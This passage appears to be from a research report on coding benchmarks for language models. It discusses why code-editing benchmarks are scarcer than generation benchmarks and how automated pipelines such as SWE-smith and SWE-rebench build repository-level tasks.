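The number of repair benchmarks is growing, but so is the number of every other kind. The next table shows how many new benchmarks Cao and colleagues counted in each year, with percentages calculated from their totals.

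| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All new code benchmarks | 210 | 316 |
| Program repair | 22 (10.5%) | 33 (10.4%) |
| Code reasoning | 19 (9.0%) | 61 (19.3%) |
| Whole-project benchmarks | 35 (16.7%) | 97 (30.7%) |

The number of new repair benchmarks rose by half, almost exactly as fast as the whole field grew. Repair's share therefore stayed the same, while code reasoning's share doubled.

The growth in whole-project benchmarks is more promising for editing. More than a dozen of the 2025 benchmarks that Cao and colleagues name are related to SWE-bench, such as SWE-bench Pro, SWE-PolyBench and Multi-SWE-bench. Others cover kinds of editing besides ordinary repair. SWE-Perf tests how well models can make real projects faster, and BackportBench tests how well they can adapt a fix to another version of a program. (The paper's appendix gives 95 for 2025 instead of 97, a negligible difference.)

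But a whole-project benchmark isn't necessarily an editing benchmark. Cao and colleagues' examples are DevEval and JavaBench, both of which Zhang and colleagues classify as generation benchmarks. The figures show that benchmarks have moved towards larger programs and that some of this growth is in editing, but they don't show how much of it is.

The years are also approximate. Cao and colleagues list WikiSQL, which dates from 2017, under 2024, and ClassEval under both 2023 and 2025. A few misplaced benchmarks could noticeably change the numbers for repair, but they are much less likely to explain why the number of whole-project benchmarks almost tripled.

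Koohestani and colleagues also find that generation's share has fallen in recent years from its peak. In their data, though, code understanding and code search gained the most, so a smaller share for generation doesn't necessarily mean a larger one for editing.

### How much people use them

Counting benchmarks does little to show which ones matter, because most are hardly used. Koohestani and colleagues rated 199 of their 273 benchmarks (73 per cent) as infrequently used, meaning that academic papers rarely cite them. A count gives each of these the same weight as HumanEval, which users downloaded about 82,000 times in July 2025 from the website Hugging Face alone. Downloads are a rough measure of popularity, since one research group may download the same file many times, but HumanEval is clearly more popular than the rarely cited benchmarks.

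Researchers also reuse HumanEval to make new benchmarks. Cao and colleagues traced at least 15 to it, more than to any other source. Koohestani and colleagues list 13 versions of HumanEval, only one of which, the fixing task from HumanEvalPack, tests editing. By these measures, generation leads editing in academic research by even more than the number of benchmarks suggests.

The leading AI companies, however, now report coding results for their newest models largely from editing benchmarks. In 2026, Anthropic reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode, OpenAI on its private Expert-SWE, and DeepSeek on an in-house test that includes editing. Leading companies have largely stopped reporting HumanEval, though the report on IQuest-Coder-V1 still includes it. These examples are too few to show how common each benchmark is across all releases.

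A few editing benchmarks can receive a great deal of attention. SWE-bench and its successors influenced how companies presented their models in 2025 and 2026 more than most of the 235 generation benchmarks combined.

 That is a judgement from these releases and from the audits that SWE-bench has attracted, as nobody has measured it directly.

However, the attention goes almost entirely to large tasks for agents. None of the scores listed above comes from CanItEdit, EDIT-Bench or any other test of small edits that a person requests in ordinary language. The shortage that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur describe is therefore real for this one kind of editing, both in the number of benchmarks and in how often companies report them.

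## Why did editing get fewer benchmarks?

The best-supported explanation is that realistic editing benchmarks take a lot of work to build. Each task needs a program that runs, a request from someone who wanted a change, and tests that accept any good answer. Few sources of code supply all three. But the work involved can't be the whole explanation, because some editing benchmarks were easy to build and researchers also built labor-intensive benchmarks for generation.

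Researchers have also attributed the shortage to how models are trained, missing records of what programmers wanted, vague requests, and habit. The explanations based on training and habit are opinions, but benchmark builders' accounts of their work provide some evidence for the other two.

### Models learn by continuing text

A language model learns mainly by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues link this training method to the focus on code generation, but only in one sentence of their review of earlier benchmarks, and they don't test the idea.

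HumanEval works well for models that can't follow instructions, because they only have to continue the text after the docstring. The software cuts the answer off when the model starts another function or class.

Editing was harder for early models. When Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-bench tasks to CodeLlama, an open model for code, it mostly produced placeholder text or unrelated code. They had to train their own version, SWE-Llama, to include an open model in their tests.

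But a model also writes an edited program one token at a time, so next-token prediction doesn't rule out editing. In the 2021 MBPP experiment, a model trained this way revised its programs after a person gave it hints. By 2023, chat models such as GPT-4 could follow editing instructions, yet most of the 2023 and 2024 benchmarks on Zhang and colleagues' list still test generation. Training may help explain HumanEval's form, but it doesn't explain why editing continued to have fewer benchmarks.

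### Realistic edits are expensive to prepare

Builders who start from real edits have to discard nearly all of them:

| Benchmark | Starting material | Left after filtering | Final tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 93,139 pull requests | 11,407 | 2,294 | 2.5% |
| AdaptEval | 4,568 functions with a link to Stack Overflow | 205 | 164 | 3.6% |
| EDIT-Bench | 2,672 accepted edits | about 470 | 109 | 4.1% |

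These losses don't directly measure the work needed to build a benchmark. Discarding more than 80,000 of SWE-bench's pull requests took hardly any human work, because a script removed those that the project hadn't accepted, that didn't resolve an issue or that didn't change any tests.

Jimenez and colleagues then had to get old versions of each project running, which was the laborious part. They read the documentation for every release and worked out by hand which version of Python and which libraries it needed. Even then, about half of the candidates typically failed when the team installed the project, applied the changes and ran the tests. The losses varied greatly between projects, with Django yielding one task for every 20 pull requests and Flask one for every 221.

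The hard part of building EDIT-Bench was the last step, in which Chi and colleagues managed to write usable tests for fewer than a quarter of the candidates.

AdaptEval took about 550 person-hours to build, or 3.4 hours per task. Its builders set up a separate environment for each project, described every change and wrote tests, which only 22 of the 164 functions already had. Each of the 150 tasks in Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode took more than 40 hours, for a total of over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Much of that time probably went into the grading rubrics, so an ordinary editing task with tests should take less time to build.

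HumanEval also has 164 problems, and OpenAI wrote them all by hand. Their solutions average about six lines, according to Sharifloo and colleagues, and most need only Python to run. HumanEval probably took less time than AdaptEval, since taking as long would have meant spending more than three hours on each of these short problems. The writers could also adjust the description, solution and tests until they matched, whereas someone who starts from a real edit has to work with the code and the request as they are.

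There are two good objections to the cost explanation. One is that editing tasks can be cheap to make if they don't have to be realistic. DebugBench and HumanEvalPack, for example, put bugs into finished programs that already had tests. Anyone who wanted another editing benchmark could have done the same with other collections of problems.

The other objection is that generation benchmarks can also be hard to build. Nine of the 15 generation benchmarks on Zhang and colleagues' list use code from whole repositories. Six of those nine run tests, so building them must have involved some of the same difficulties as building SWE-bench. Researchers were evidently willing to do this work for generation.

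Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering*, report that building the dataset often takes 50 to 75 per cent of the effort behind a paper. The figure comes from a workshop they held with other researchers. They blame the lack of shared tools, which leads each group to build its benchmark from scratch. This applies to all kinds of software benchmarks, so it doesn't show that editing benchmarks take more effort to build than generation benchmarks. But they list how to create realistic editing and refactoring benchmarks as an open research question.

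### Projects record the change but not the request

A project's version history shows which lines changed and when, but often not what the programmer was trying to achieve. Zhang and colleagues name this as one of the main obstacles to building AdaptEval.

Two annotators had to reconstruct the requests. They compared each Stack Overflow snippet with the developer's version and searched the commit messages, comments and discussions to find out why the developer changed it. They described each change in at most 50 words and checked each other's work, and a third person settled disagreements. The resulting instructions are plausible, but they describe what the developer did, which may not be what the developer would have asked for.

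Task descriptions are easier to find for generation than for editing. A finished function often has a docstring describing what it should do. An edit has a comparable description only if someone reported an issue first or wrote a detailed commit message.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much requiring a linked issue limits the number of tasks. It first collected 32,079 tasks from pull requests that were linked to an issue. It then dropped that requirement and used a language model to write the task descriptions from the pull requests and their code. This added more than 120,000 tasks, nearly four times as many, even though they came only from projects that had already yielded a task.

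A model that sees the solution can give it away in the description, so the team had to filter out suspicious cases. Generated descriptions may still be good enough for training. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on solutions to tasks with different kinds of description. It solved 7.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after training with model-written issues, 7.8 per cent with the original issues and 6.4 per cent with a fixed text. But the margins of error were more than a percentage point, so the experiment can't show that the wording mattered.

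Who wrote the request matters more for a benchmark. EDIT-Bench was meant to measure how well a model handles what people really type, and a generated issue can't test that. Chi and colleagues had to build a code editor extension to collect such requests.

### A vague request has many good answers

A request to "simplify this" may have dozens of good edits, and a fair test has to accept them all. Chi and colleagues discarded about 360 candidate problems. Some must have been discarded for this reason, since their annotators dropped problems that stayed ambiguous. Others were hard to run, and the totals don't separate the two groups.

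The audits of SWE-bench Verified and EDIT-Bench support this explanation, since both found tests that reject good solutions. Attempts to automate the check also show how hard it is. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, trained a language model on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified and then tested it on 413 reviews it hadn't seen:

| What the model had to judge | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer |
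|---|---|---|
| Whether the task would take over an hour | 81% | 76% |
| Whether the description is clear enough | 79% | 80% |
| Whether the tests check the fix fairly | 67% | 56% |

The last column follows from the number of reviews in each group. On clarity, the trained model did no better than always giving the same answer. It was somewhat able to recognise unfair tests, but it was wrong about a third of the time.

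Generation benchmarks have this problem too. Sharifloo and colleagues examined the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, a generation benchmark whose tasks use many software libraries. All six models they tested failed the same 76 tasks. Many of the failures came from vague descriptions combined with strict tests, such as a test that expected particular column names in a file. BigCodeBench was published despite these flaws. Ambiguity makes all benchmarks harder to build well, but it probably affects editing benchmarks more because people who can point to existing code tend to write shorter requests.

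### Researchers kept using what they knew

HumanEval came early and is cheap to run, with only 164 short prompts and tests that finish quickly on an ordinary computer. With SWE-bench, by contrast, Jimenez and colleagues could afford to test GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks, and they created SWE-bench Lite partly because the full benchmark was slow and expensive to run.

Researchers also like to compare their results with earlier ones, which favours benchmarks that others have already used. HumanEval had 5,845 citations by August 2025, compared with 524 for LiveCodeBench and 240 for BigCodeBench. The last two date from 2024 and had less time to collect citations, but HumanEval still averaged about 1,400 a year, almost four times LiveCodeBench's rate. Some of HumanEval's citations are for Codex, which the same paper introduced.

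All three benchmarks test generation, so their citation counts show only how strong the habit is there. For editing, the argument comes from Satish Chandra's BLOG@CACM post, *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*. Chandra is a software engineer at Google and a co-author of the study of failed editing requests there. Researchers have proposed benchmarks for debugging, code review and code transformation, but Chandra observes that none is commonly adopted.

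Chandra suspects that editing has fewer benchmarks because two groups of researchers want different things. Machine-learning researchers prefer large benchmarks with automatic scoring, which they can use to track their models' improvement. Companies that build models also have a commercial reason to compete on popular leaderboards. Software engineers want tests that closely match a particular product. Such tests take a lot of work to prepare, so they tend to be small. They may also be complicated to run or need people to score the results, which makes them useless to machine-learning researchers.

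This is explicitly a conjecture, and it better explains why editing benchmarks go unused than why few people build them. But the two are connected, because people have less reason to spend hundreds of hours building a benchmark that few will run. Leading companies don't report scores on CanItEdit or EDIT-Bench, which fits this pattern.

Habit may have delayed the move to editing, but it didn't prevent it. SWE-bench became the standard test for coding agents even though it was expensive to run, came two years after HumanEval and tested something most models couldn't do. It also met the machine-learning researchers' requirements, with thousands of tasks, automatic scoring and plenty of room for improvement.

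### Building tasks automatically

If editing has fewer benchmarks because its tasks were expensive to build, the number should have grown once they became cheaper. Since 2025, researchers have had several ways of building repository-level tasks in bulk.

Yang and colleagues' SWE-smith reverses the order of work in SWE-bench. Instead of finding old bug fixes and then trying to get each old version of the project running, it starts with a current version that works and breaks it. An agent installs the project and runs its tests. A person spends about eight minutes checking the installation and making the test results readable for a script. The software then creates hundreds of faulty versions and keeps those that fail at least one existing test. It has several ways of introducing faults:

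| Method | Share of attempts that broke a test | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| A script alters the code, for example by removing a condition | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| The software combines several earlier bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |

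The result was 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects, for about 20 hours of human work and $1,360. That is less than two seconds of work per task, compared with 3.4 hours for AdaptEval. The $1,360 includes written issues for only about 10,000 of the tasks. At two and a half cents each, issues for the rest would have cost about another $1,000.

These tasks all involve repairing artificial bugs, which seem to be less useful than real ones, at least for training. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that models trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real issues, did slightly better than models trained on SWE-smith.

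Other pipelines collect real changes, as SWE-bench does, but leave the installation to a language model. In SWE-rebench, the model reads a project's documentation, writes installation instructions and corrects them if they fail. This worked for at least one task in 31 per cent of the projects. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a prepared template for each programming language, so it only has to fill in details such as version numbers. On the same 2,377 Python pull requests, this produced 2.4 times as many working environments as an earlier method.

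The next table compares how many candidates each pipeline kept. The candidates are pull requests that passed the first filters, which differ somewhat between pipelines.

| Pipeline | Programming languages | Candidates | Finished tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, installed by hand | 1 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20.1% |
| SWE-rebench | 1 | about 153,400 | 21,336 | 13.9% |
| SWE-Bench++ | 11 | 137,048 | 11,133 | 8.1% |
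| SWE-rebench V2 | 20 | about 580,000 | 32,079 | 5.5% |

The automated pipelines discard more candidates than the manual one did, partly because SWE-bench used twelve popular and well-maintained projects. They still produce more tasks because a failed attempt uses only computer time, so they can try far more pull requests.

Success also depends on the programming language. In SWE-Bench++, about 40 per cent of candidates in Python, Go and TypeScript got a working environment, compared with 27 per cent in Java, 19 per cent in Rust and around 10 per cent in C, C++ and C#. The method has still gradually spread beyond Python. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes an agent that built 1,077 tasks in several languages from 431 projects, whereas the earlier SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 41 projects.

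SWE-Bench++ also includes edits that add new features, which SWE-bench mostly had to leave out. Tests for a new feature often call a function that doesn't exist yet, so they crash on the old code. SWE-bench's filter treated such crashes as a sign of an unfair task, while SWE-Bench++ treats them as a sign that the feature is missing. If the tests depend on names the description doesn't mention, SWE-Bench++ adds those names to the description. In a sample of 488 tasks, 31 per cent added new features.

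### Errors in the automated tasks

Some tasks run but are flawed. In SWE-Bench++, only 39 per cent of the candidates with a working environment passed the later checks for unstable results and for tests that don't match the description. The team still hired 82 people to review tasks by hand for a more reliable subset.

Some faults are hard to detect with a script. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a simple check can accept an environment where the intended tests never run, because the test command finishes without reporting an error. The coding model's developers raised the success rate of their environment builder from 16.5 to 57.2 per cent and produced over 100,000 environments.

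To filter out unclear descriptions, the second version of SWE-rebench keeps a task only if three language models all rate its description as adequate. It also runs each task three times and discards those with changing results. Badertdinov and colleagues still attach warnings to individual tasks whose tests may be too strict or whose descriptions may be incomplete, so they evidently expect some faulty tasks to get through.

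Careful checking is still expensive. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) used a leading coding agent to establish how many tests a correct installation should find, with three independent attempts at each project. Because of the cost, it limited its benchmark to 200 projects.

### Did cheaper tasks lead to more benchmarks?

In Cao and colleagues' survey, the number of new benchmarks with tasks set in whole projects almost tripled from 2024 to 2025, just as automated pipelines for building them appeared. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* lists SWE-bench and two successors from 2024 as manually curated, and SWE-bench-Live and SWE-Perf, both from 2025, as automatically curated. One of the manually curated successors, SWE-bench-java, has only 91 tasks from six projects. SWE-bench-Live began with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and *SWE-bench Goes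 Live!* (2025) describes a plan to add new ones every month with almost no manual work.

The timing fits the cost explanation but doesn't prove it. SWE-bench was also becoming famous during these years, and researchers may have copied it for that reason. Agents were improving too, which made hard repository-level tasks more useful. Repair's share of all new benchmarks stayed at about 10 per cent, so cheaper construction didn't noticeably change it.

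Most of the automatically built tasks haven't gone into benchmarks. SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2 and KAT-Coder's environments are mainly for training, in which a model attempts a task and learns from whether the tests pass. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach, in which agents turn repository changes into training tasks and other models filter out the bad ones. Of SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks, only 294 became part of its benchmark.

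A benchmark needs only a few hundred reliable tasks, whereas training needs as many as possible. Every extra task also makes a benchmark more expensive to run. SWE-Bench++ tested models on only 1,782 of its 11,133 tasks to keep the cost manageable. Automation has removed much of the work of installing projects, but the tasks still have to be checked, and running models on them still costs money.

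Small edits have benefited much less because the pipelines need projects that already have tests and, in most cases, issues that describe the change. A request typed into a code editor comes with neither a test nor an explanation. In 2025, the coding agent that Chi and colleagues tried reliably installed the right software, even for JavaScript, but people had to write the tests. Newer agents may do better.

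Benchmarks multiplied where automation could supply what a task needs and remained rare where people still had to write the tests. This is the strongest evidence that editing has fewer benchmarks because they take more work to build. Other causes could have produced the same pattern, particularly the growing interest in agents, which drew attention away from small edits at about the same time.

However, the work required doesn't stop developers who are determined to build a benchmark. When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, tens of thousands of automatically built tasks were already available to download, but Cognition still had maintainers put more than a week's work into each FrontierCode task.
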